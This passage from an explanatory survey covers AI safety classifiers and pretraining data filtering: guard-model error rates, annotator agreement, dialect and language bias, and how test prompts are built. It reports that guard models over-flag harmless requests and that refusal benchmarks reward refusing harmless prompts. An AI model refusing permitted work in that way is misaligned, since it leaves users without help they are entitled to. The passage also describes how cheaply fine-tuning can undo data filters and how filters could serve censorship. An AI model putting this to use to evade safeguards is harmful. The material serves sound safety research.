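False positives are fairly easy to find because the developer can read a sample of the flagged texts. False negatives are harder to find because they are scattered among the unflagged texts, which nobody has a reason to read. Of the million prompts, 970,700 are not flagged, and 500 of those are harmful.

The developer can estimate how many harmful prompts the filter missed by labelling a random sample of the unflagged prompts. Suppose none of 1,000 sampled prompts is harmful. If a share q of the unflagged prompts were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on q. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same bound. At that bound, about 2,900 of the 970,700 unflagged prompts would be harmful.

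The sample shows only that recall is probably at least 77%, because the filter caught 9,500 harmful prompts and may have missed up to 2,900. Even if the filter missed 500 harmful prompts, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. To lower the upper bound to 1,000 missed prompts, the developer would have to label about 2,900 prompts and find none harmful, and with 500 missed the chance of that is only 22%.

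A developer can sample more heavily from prompts that scored just below the threshold, where most of the misses may be. This is good for adjusting the threshold, but worse for ruling out a large number of harmful prompts that the classifier confidently scored as safe. Suppose that 50,000 of the unflagged prompts scored just below the threshold, and the developer labels 500 of these and 500 of the remaining 920,700. If four of the first 500 are harmful and none of the second 500, the best estimate is 400 missed prompts. But finding none in a sample of 500 only puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of harmful prompts in the larger group, so that group could still contain about 5,500 of them.

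A second classifier can provide another estimate of the first one's recall. Suppose it catches 8,000 harmful prompts in the whole collection, including 7,600 of the 9,500 that the first one caught. If the two make independent errors, the first classifier's recall is 7,600 out of 8,000, or 95%, and the total number of harmful prompts is about 10,000. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same prompts, which makes this method overestimate recall.

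Labeling mistakes in the sample can matter more than any of this. If labelers wrongly mark 1% of harmless prompts as harmful, they will report about ten harmful prompts in the sample of 1,000. The developer would then estimate 9,700 missed prompts when there are 500.

### Human labels and agreement

To check the labels, developers usually have at least two people label the same texts independently and then measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

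κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 prompts. Both call 20 harmful and 65 harmless, the first alone calls another 10 harmful, and the second alone calls another 5 harmful. They agree on 85% of the prompts. The first labels 30% of the prompts harmful and the second labels 25% harmful, so they would agree on 60% by chance (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75). Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

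Fleiss' kappa extends the method to three or more annotators. Observed agreement becomes the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over the texts, and chance agreement comes from the overall share of each label. Suppose three people label five prompts. All three call the first harmful, two call the second harmful, and nobody calls the others harmful. All three pairs agree on four of the prompts and one of the three pairs agrees on the second, so observed agreement is 87%. Five of the 15 labels are "harmful", so chance agreement is (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 56%, which gives a kappa of 0.70.

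Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. If two annotators each mark 10 of 1,000 prompts as harmful, and both mark five of the same prompts, they agree on 99% of the prompts but kappa is only 0.49. Almost everything in a sample of unflagged text is harmless, so the developer should report the table of counts along with kappa.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. To check the labels in his test, Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 texts. On 25 texts from Aegis, a public collection, the models agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.91) but less well with the collection's own labels (0.68 and 0.61). The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the problem because the original labels could be wrong, the two models could share a mistake, or Aegis could follow a different policy.

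Agreement varies with what the annotators have to judge. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed less on a criterion that involved the author's attitude, such as whether the author endorsed a view. Tasawong and colleagues found more disagreement about culturally specific texts than about generic ones. In Thailand, for instance, some annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not.

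Annotators can also share a bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. In another experiment, annotators who learned the likely dialect of a tweet became less likely to call it offensive. If no one on a team knows the dialect, its members may agree with each other and still be wrong. A classifier trained on their labels would then look accurate when tested against those labels.

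### Error rates of guard models

Hu ran four guard models and six general-purpose models on the same texts, about 1,200 from six public test sets:

| | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The guard models flagged fewer harmless texts than the general-purpose models, but two of them missed a third or more of the harmful ones. WildGuard and Aegis had the most balanced results, though their training data overlapped with the test sets of the same names. The general-purpose models are small and fairly old, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, raised their average by flagging 85% of harmless texts. A newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 19% of harmful ones on a slightly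 larger set.

These rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest when option A was "flag" and option B was "do not flag". When Hu swapped the two options, the model flagged 33%. A developer who uses a general-purpose model as a classifier therefore needs to measure its errors with the exact instructions it will receive.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on four models' answers. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, with a false positive rate of 9.1% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. Its F1 was 91%, compared with 88% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, 87% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 67% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard both missed harmful text more often than they flagged harmless text.

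Two features of *TRACE* limit what it can show about human judgement and real traffic. Most of the labels come from a majority vote of three language models, one of them from the Qwen family, so a guard model could score well by making the same mistakes as they do. The safe prompts also come from real conversations and the unsafe ones from a collection built for safety tests, so a guard model might partly tell them apart by style.

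The two comparisons gave conflicting results for ShieldGemma. In Hu's test it rarely flagged harmless text and missed half of the harmful text, but Wu and colleagues found that it flagged far too much. ShieldGemma judges text under separate policies for four kinds of harm, and the results may differ because the researchers supplied the policies or combined the verdicts differently. Neither result is a safe basis for choosing or rejecting the model until someone tests both set-ups on the same texts.

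The choice of harmless texts can change a false positive rate even more than the choice of model. Llama Guard 3 flagged less than 0.1% of ordinary harmless queries on average across five collections, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). Its rate was roughly 70 to 80 times as high in Hu's test, which includes prompts chosen because they look harmful. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 18% and 29% of the prompts in PHTest, all of which are harmless but sound harmful. The paper was comparing these models with its own, which flagged 10%.

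Some of these errors happen because harmless prompts contain words associated with attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which also presents a competing guard model, tested harmless prompts containing one, two or three such words. The false positive rate of one model, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, but the 3.5% represents only four prompts.

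If recall on the million prompts stayed at 95%, precision would be 91% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but less than 5% with a rate of 20%. A web corpus probably contains mostly ordinary text, while a collection of prompts from security forums would be closer to the difficult tests. The developer can find out which false positive rate applies by labelling a random sample of the actual data.

A low false positive rate means little if the model hardly flags anything. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares guard models in many languages, therefore highlights the best false positive rates only among models with a recall of at least 50%.

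### Differences by language, dialect, group and harm

Tasawong and colleagues tested safety classifiers on prompts in seven Southeast Asian languages and on English versions of the same prompts. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. On general safety topics, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Llama Guard 4's score fell from 92.6 to 84.6 and Qwen3Guard's from 94.1 to 90.6. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

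The models did much worse on requests for content that breaks local taboos. Their scores fell by about 36 points, and by nearly as much in English, which suggests that they lacked knowledge of the culture more than of the language. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted the set's many sensitive requests as safe, and this measure falls when a smaller share of the examples is harmful. When the researchers tested answers instead of requests, they counted sensitive ones as harmful, and the scores fell by 21 points.

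In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guard models had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69% on English and 57% on Chinese. For languages with less training data, the pattern is different. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, found that guard models did best in English and warns that English results overstate their performance elsewhere. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that one possible cause of differences between languages is that a classifier may learn to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. That would raise both the false positive rate and recall, so *HaloGuard 1.0* reports both error rates for each of 17 languages.

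Classifiers make similar errors with dialects of English. In one of the studies reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used toxicity model, which scored text in that dialect 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English. Ghimire argues that applying a threshold turns this difference in scores into a difference in treatment. If a harmless post scores 0.30 in standard English and 0.54 in the dialect, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes only the dialect version.

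Filters may worsen an existing shortage of text in African American Language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove a disproportionate share of it.

However, classifiers can err in opposite directions. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on five English dialects, including Indian and Jamaican English. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation service missed too many toxic ones. Lowering the threshold for dialect text would catch more toxic prompts but also flag more harmless ones.

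Moderation systems that rely on words for identity groups can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on such words. The services flagged too much harmless text that mentioned Black people, Jews, Muslims or gay people, including replies to hate speech. They also missed hate speech in coded language that named no group, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people or people with disabilities. Similar errors appear in Hu's test, where Llama-3.1-8B flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents, and OLMo passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

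Researchers need to know which sentences are actually harmful, as well as which ones a classifier flags, to show that it makes more errors on one group. Stranisci and colleagues found a higher rate of flags on sentences mentioning transgender people, but this could partly reflect more abuse in those sentences. Comparing the share of harmless sentences flagged for each group, the false positive rate, would remove that explanation.

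The type of harm can make an even larger difference than language or dialect. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on several collections of biased text, and the model's F1 ranged from 0% to 90%. It did well on openly hateful text but very poorly on stereotypes, which may contain no hostile words. One of Hu's test sets covers 14 kinds of harm, but ShieldGemma's policy covers only four, so the model missed most of the harmful texts.

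Measuring these differences requires enough labelled text from each group. If a classifier flags none of 20 harmless prompts in Burmese, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate in that language is still 14%. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need about 300 harmless Burmese prompts with no false positives. They would also need a separate set of harmful Burmese prompts to measure the miss rate.

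## Removing harmful text from training data

A filter's error rates measure how well it sorts documents, but a language model trained on the remaining documents may still learn a dangerous fact from the few harmful texts the filter missed, or piece it together from harmless ones. To test what a model knows after filtering, researchers pretrain one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then give both the same tests.

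Developers filter data before pretraining because knowledge is hard to remove from a model afterwards. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, often only suppresses that knowledge, and a little further training can bring it back. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and anyone can then train the model further.

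Pretraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models that could not help much with a weapon even if they were trained on unfiltered data. Researchers therefore measure related knowledge that is harmless in itself. Many use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

### Choosing a filter by training on its output

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

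| Method | Runs on |
|---|---|
| Classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples | a small language model |
| Classifier prompted with a written policy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model |
| Loss comparison using a model fine-tuned on harmful documents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Loss comparison using a model with harmful documents in its prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Bag-of-words model that also counts pairs of words | no language model |
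| List of hazardous names, scored by how densely they occur | no language model |

The team had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. A helpful-only version of the same model wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. On this test set, the prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

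Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tested whether adding another method improved the filtering. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained them. Adding the prompted classifier as a second stage gave worse results, and a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

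This surprised Chen and colleagues because the prompted classifier had done best in the earlier comparison. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions may capture a subtle definition of harm less well than labelled examples do. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first is plausible because every harmful document in the test was a model's answer to an exam question, whereas a real one might be a scanned report or a long forum thread with one relevant post. The ranking on synthetic documents did not predict which filter would work, and the team discovered this only because it went on to pretrain models.

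The team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the selected threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. The calculation is

points above chance without the filter = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7

points above chance with the filter = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8

reduction = (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33%

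As a share of the original 33.7%, the same drop would be only 9%. Subtracting the chance level is reasonable because a model can get those 25 points by guessing, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points, so if those margins are independent, the true reduction could easily be from about 26% to 40%.

The 25% chance level may also be too low. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP. If cues like answer length let a model with no relevant knowledge score 28% instead of 25%, the filter would have removed 2.9 of the 5.7 points that reflect relevant knowledge, or about half.

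The filter had no significant effect on the team's tests of prose, code, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology, and the results for mathematics were noisy. The team replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples, and a shortage of data cannot explain the lower WMDP score.

### How much a keyword list removes

O'Brien and colleagues aimed their filter for *Deep Ignorance* at a narrower target, the biology in WMDP, and published far more detail about what it removed. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, which they call the annealing phase, also included many scientific papers and question-and-answer texts.

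The filter began with a keyword list. The makers of WMDP had collected 24,453 papers on the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of them and then recheck each term. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the risky papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document containing two or more of them.

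A small classifier, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The researchers' "strong" filter did not use the classifier and deleted everything that the list flagged. Their "weak" filter used the list alone for the web pages and added the classifier only in the annealing phase.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
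|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The multiple-choice row leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the row below it, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others, which makes it harder to guess by comparing them. Chance is 25% in both rows. By the formula Chen and colleagues used, the strong filter removed 42% of the model's advantage over chance on the multiple-choice questions and all of it when the model saw one answer at a time.

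The gap between the two filters is too small to rank them. The multiple-choice test has 868 questions, so a difference of one or two points could easily be luck, and the researchers trained only one model with each filter.

Much of what the keyword list removed was harmless. On a test set in which roughly a third of the documents contained the target knowledge, the list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, which implies that it flagged about 70% of the harmless documents. The test was deliberately difficult, since many of the harmless documents were general biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged. Even so, the list removed 8.42% of a corpus of 410 million documents, or about 35 million. When O'Brien and colleagues ran both stages on the web pages, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94%. The classifier would therefore have restored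 almost nine in ten of the documents that the list removed.

For their main experiments, the researchers instead set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing data. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would be right for someone who considered missing a harmful document about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

Running both stages on all the data, including building the list and training the classifier, took 0.83% of the computing operations needed to train the model. Filtering took a larger share of machine time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours if it used all of them throughout, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. However, a developer can filter the corpus once and then train any number of models on it.

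### Whether the knowledge stays out

O'Brien and colleagues next tested how easily the models could acquire the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each one for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the WMDP biology papers. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance rather than robustness because they expect enough good data to defeat any filter. Models protected only by safety training after pretraining lost that protection more than ten times as quickly as the filtered models. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

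Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is a weak barrier and expect data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. If data is the main obstacle, a filter offers much more protection when the removed text is scarce than when anyone can find it with a search engine.

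Relearning may be slower still if models are also trained to suppress the unwanted knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered the data and also trained models to get worse at medicine during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

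Filtering training data offers little protection when the prompt contains the missing information, because the model can still read and use it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in the prompt.

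This is a serious limitation for any product that searches the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right page could also read it without the model's help, although a capable model may explain what the page leaves unclear. The same weakness could be useful in a product whose developer controls access, because the developer could give approved biologists a database of the missing papers while everyone else uses the model without it.

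The researchers also tried replacing knowledge instead of only removing it. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, either subtly or heavily enough to be obvious, and added the results to the annealing data. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. If so, a rewrite that changes every fact in a document can still teach a model something about the topic.

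### Filtering tokens instead of documents

ModernBERT can read only a limited amount of text at once, so O'Brien and colleagues divided long documents into chunks and deleted the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The filter could therefore remove a long, otherwise harmless document because of one relevant passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to avoid this loss by removing only the relevant tokens.

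In one experiment, researchers wanted their models to lose medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology. One training document describes a water-saving indoor farm and mentions in passing that its sterile conditions reduce food-borne illness. A document filter has to keep or discard the entire article, while a token filter can hide only the words about illness.

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the token as context but is not trained to predict it. Removal also skips this training, but replaces the token with a placeholder so that the model never sees it. Removal makes some sentences incoherent, but it gives the model less chance to learn about medicine from context.

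Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

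They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times as much compute a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, while removing documents produced one of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Rathi and Radford also trained models with 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at biology, so the method's advantage did not come simply from removing more text.

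The ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the 7,000-fold figure. The unfiltered models spanned only two or three orders of magnitude in compute, so the estimate appears to depend on extending their trend to models smaller than any in the experiment. The methods differed less on two medical exams, where both lowered accuracy to about chance, although token filtering lowered it further on one. The difference was clearer when the models wrote answers to common health questions. Those trained with token filtering gave many irrelevant, repetitive or false replies.

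### Wrong labels and low thresholds

Filters learn from labels that are partly wrong. Even Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained mistakes. To test how much these errors matter, the researchers randomly reversed some of the classifier's decisions before filtering. Reversing one in ten, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

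When the classifier was fairly accurate, a small increase in its error rate made the filter much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high. A small improvement to a good classifier may therefore make the filter much more effective. However, the experiment used random errors, while real classifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes. For example, a filter that misses every document in one language could leave a model with a complete account of a topic.

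A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. This removes more harmless text, but it also removes nearly all the harmful text, and a sufficiently large model can learn the harmless subject from what remains. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. With enough compute, models trained on heavily filtered data came closer to the goal of performing poorly on medicine and well in general. But removing more tokens also made the models worse at everything.

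Token classifiers do not need very precise labels. Those trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at filtering tokens than those trained on labels for individual tokens. In another experiment, a larger token classifier trained on the decisions of a smaller, weaker one outperformed it, whereas a larger document classifier trained in the same way did worse than the smaller one. Being able to use imprecise labels could be important for dangerous subjects, for which expert labels are scarce.

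Medicine is easier to separate than many subjects that developers worry about. It has a distinctive vocabulary and a large literature, and the researchers could label it with models much more capable than those they were training. Rathi and Radford warn that labelling will become harder when the model in training is as capable as the best available labeller. They also note that their classifier detects text about medicine, which may not be the text that makes a model good at medicine.

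### The costs of removing too much

The most immediate side effect of filtering is weaker performance in neighbouring sciences. In the Anthropic experiments, an overly aggressive weapons filter did the most damage to chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology even with token filtering, though not in other sciences. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, perhaps because its keywords include terms that appear in ordinary medical advice, such as "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

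O'Brien and colleagues take the small drop in test scores as evidence that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That inference is reasonable for the exams they used, but those exams cover only some of what a model learns from 35 million documents. A model could lose most of what it knew about a rare disease without a noticeable change in its MMLU score. The researchers acknowledge that deleting so many documents may affect the model in ways that standard tests do not reveal.

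Filters can also remove text by and about minorities. The best-known example is C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from web pages in 2019. They discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that this filter had disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups. Because a word list ignores context, it treats a slur the same way whether the writer is using it as an insult, quoting it or reclaiming it, and it can remove discussions of sexual health along with pornography. Developers now have better classifiers, but the errors described earlier for dialects and for sentences about transgender people show that filters can still wrongly remove such text.

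Removing most toxic text from the training data makes a model less likely to produce such text, but may also make it less able to recognise it. Rathi and Radford cite two studies, by Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025), in which reducing toxic text in pretraining made models worse at identifying toxic content and harder to train to respond to it properly. Maini and colleagues similarly found that training on only the safest text made attacks more successful. O'Brien and colleagues later tested the models from that experiment and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to tamper with.

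These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Knowledge of a laboratory method consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents can prevent a model from learning it. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or to comply with harmful requests, requires no special facts, and a model can learn it from ordinary language. A filter is therefore unlikely to remove the propensity and may remove the examples that would have helped the model recognise it. This is still a hypothesis, because no one has tested both kinds of filtering on the same models with the same methods.

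Rathi and Radford's experiment on refusals partly addresses the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

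Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Medical terms stand out because the model has rarely or never trained on them. Most toxic sentences, however, consist of common words that the model has seen in harmless contexts. A lack of training on a topic can therefore help a model refuse questions about it when the topic has its own vocabulary, but this does not refute the findings about toxicity.

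Filtering also makes refusals less precise. Rathi and Radford used models' internal activity to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease, and got worse results with filtered models than with the unfiltered one. A developer who removed both subjects might easily make the model refuse all medical questions but struggle to make it refuse only those about infectious disease.

Developers can reverse some of these losses. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could teach a filtered model a removed subject with fairly little training, because models gain most of the relevant ability early on. A company could offer the filtered version to the public and the restored version to hospitals or laboratories. Restoring the subject would not help people who had only the public version, and it would work only for text that the developer knew it had removed.

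### The same filter in a censor's hands

Filters can also be used to remove text for reasons other than safety. The method in *Deep Ignorance* starts from a collection of unwanted documents, extracts their vocabulary and removes similar text, so it would work in much the same way on accounts of a massacre as on papers about viruses. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who improve such methods are unintentionally building tools for censorship.

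A censor could use a keyword list or a set of blocked websites to remove particular facts or historical events from training data. A classifier built on a language model could also remove a viewpoint, however its supporters express it. Filtering pretraining data is expensive and requires access to the whole training process, so only governments and large companies can do it. But it is harder to get around than a refusal, because a model that declines to discuss an event may still reveal information about it, while one that never read about the event can't do so unless someone supplies the information.

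Ball and Hackemann draw their main evidence from China, where regulations since 2023 have required generated content to reflect "socialist core values". They cite reporting from 2024 that Chinese companies remove problematic material from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has also developed a corpus of approved text. Developers elsewhere who train on Chinese web pages inherit the gaps that censorship has left in those pages. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese.

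These reports show that governments use pretraining filters for censorship, but not that safety research helped them do it. The Chinese practices began before Anthropic or O'Brien and colleagues published their experiments, and keyword lists are a much older technique. New research might still make such censorship more effective. With token filtering, a censor could delete a few sentences about an event from millions of articles and keep the rest. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works best on precise facts from few sources, it would work particularly well on a suppressed historical event.

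The weaknesses of filtering would hinder a censor less than a safety team. A filtered model can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt, but a government that also controls search results can keep it out of the prompt. People could fine-tune an open-weight model on the history that was removed, but only if they had the texts and knew that something was missing.

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They count a filter as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge their decisions. Removing political history would clearly be misuse by that standard, but it would be hard to say the same of withholding instructions for a biological weapon. Outsiders can apply the standard only if they know what a developer has removed.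 Ball and Hackemann's proposals include better auditing of models and competition among a variety of developers, so that no single filter determines what people can learn.

### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers include basic data filtering in their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta's filters for Llama 3 removed personal information, adult material and websites known for unsafe content. Developers of some biological models go further and exclude data on certain viruses.

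Few developers explain how they filter for dangerous knowledge. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements from developers who said they did, including OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models. None described the method in detail, and none reported the amount of text removed or the measured effect on what the model could do. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the general secrecy about pretraining data to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Anthropic gives more detail about methods and results in its comparison of classifiers, but that was an experiment, and the company does not say there which of its released models, if any, used the chosen filter.

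The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers data curation at length, but the safety results in its summary are for the finished model. Beam refuses or changes the subject in response to 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures do not separate the effect of filtering from that of later safety training. They also do not show how the model would behave if someone else trained it further, which is possible because its weights are public.

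## Collecting harmful prompts for evaluation

A test of refusal may have only a few hundred prompts, so one wrong label matters much more than it would in a training corpus. Such a test needs requests that a model should refuse, but every source of these requests also includes some that are harmless, vague or nonsensical.

### Where test prompts come from

Researchers wrote the prompts by hand for 70 of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, and most of the writers were the datasets' own authors. One method is to list categories of harm and write the same number of prompts for each. SafeBench, for example, has 50 prompts in each of ten categories, including legal, financial and health advice. Most questions on these three subjects are harmless, though a company may not want its chatbot to act as a lawyer or a doctor. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly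 Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o flagged at most 2% of the prompts in each of the three categories.

Fewer datasets come from crowdworkers or entrants in online competitions, who talk to a model and try to make it misbehave. Their messages are more natural, but a conversation that ends in a harmful request may begin with several harmless ones, so a researcher who splits it into single prompts will collect both.

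Logs of real conversations should be the best guide to what people ask, yet Röttger and colleagues found very few datasets of this kind. Most logged requests are harmless, so a classifier that searches them for harmful ones may have low precision. Many messages also make sense only with the earlier ones. A request to "do the same for the second one" may be dangerous in its original conversation but is meaningless as a test prompt on its own.

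Many researchers take prompts from older sets instead. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that the most reused set was AdvBench, a list of 520 short harmful instructions from 2023. An older set may have been made for a different purpose, such as training a moderation system. That requires harmless examples as well as harmful ones, and the harmless ones can end up in a test if someone copies the prompts without checking the labels.

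Templates and language models produce prompts in much larger numbers. HolisticBias, a test for social bias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. Nobody is likely to read them all, and some combinations may make little sense. The SafetyPrompts review includes 102 datasets published after 2022, and language models wrote 21 of them entirely. For CySecBench, the cybersecurity set described earlier, one model listed 657 terms related to attacks and another wrote prompts around them, which produced a final set of 12,662 prompts, or about 19 per term. With so many variations, some prompts probably ask for nothing in particular or for something technically impossible.

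### What unsuitable prompts do to a refusal rate

Suppose that 20 of the 100 prompts in a test are harmless. A model that answers those 20 and refuses the other 80 has made no mistakes, but it appears to fail on 20% of the test. In general,

measured refusal rate = share of harmful prompts × refusal rate on them + share of harmless prompts × refusal rate on them

The second term raises a model's score for refusing harmless requests, which can hide its failures on harmful ones. A model that refuses 70 of the 80 harmful prompts and 15 of the 20 harmless ones scores 85%, five points more than the perfect model.

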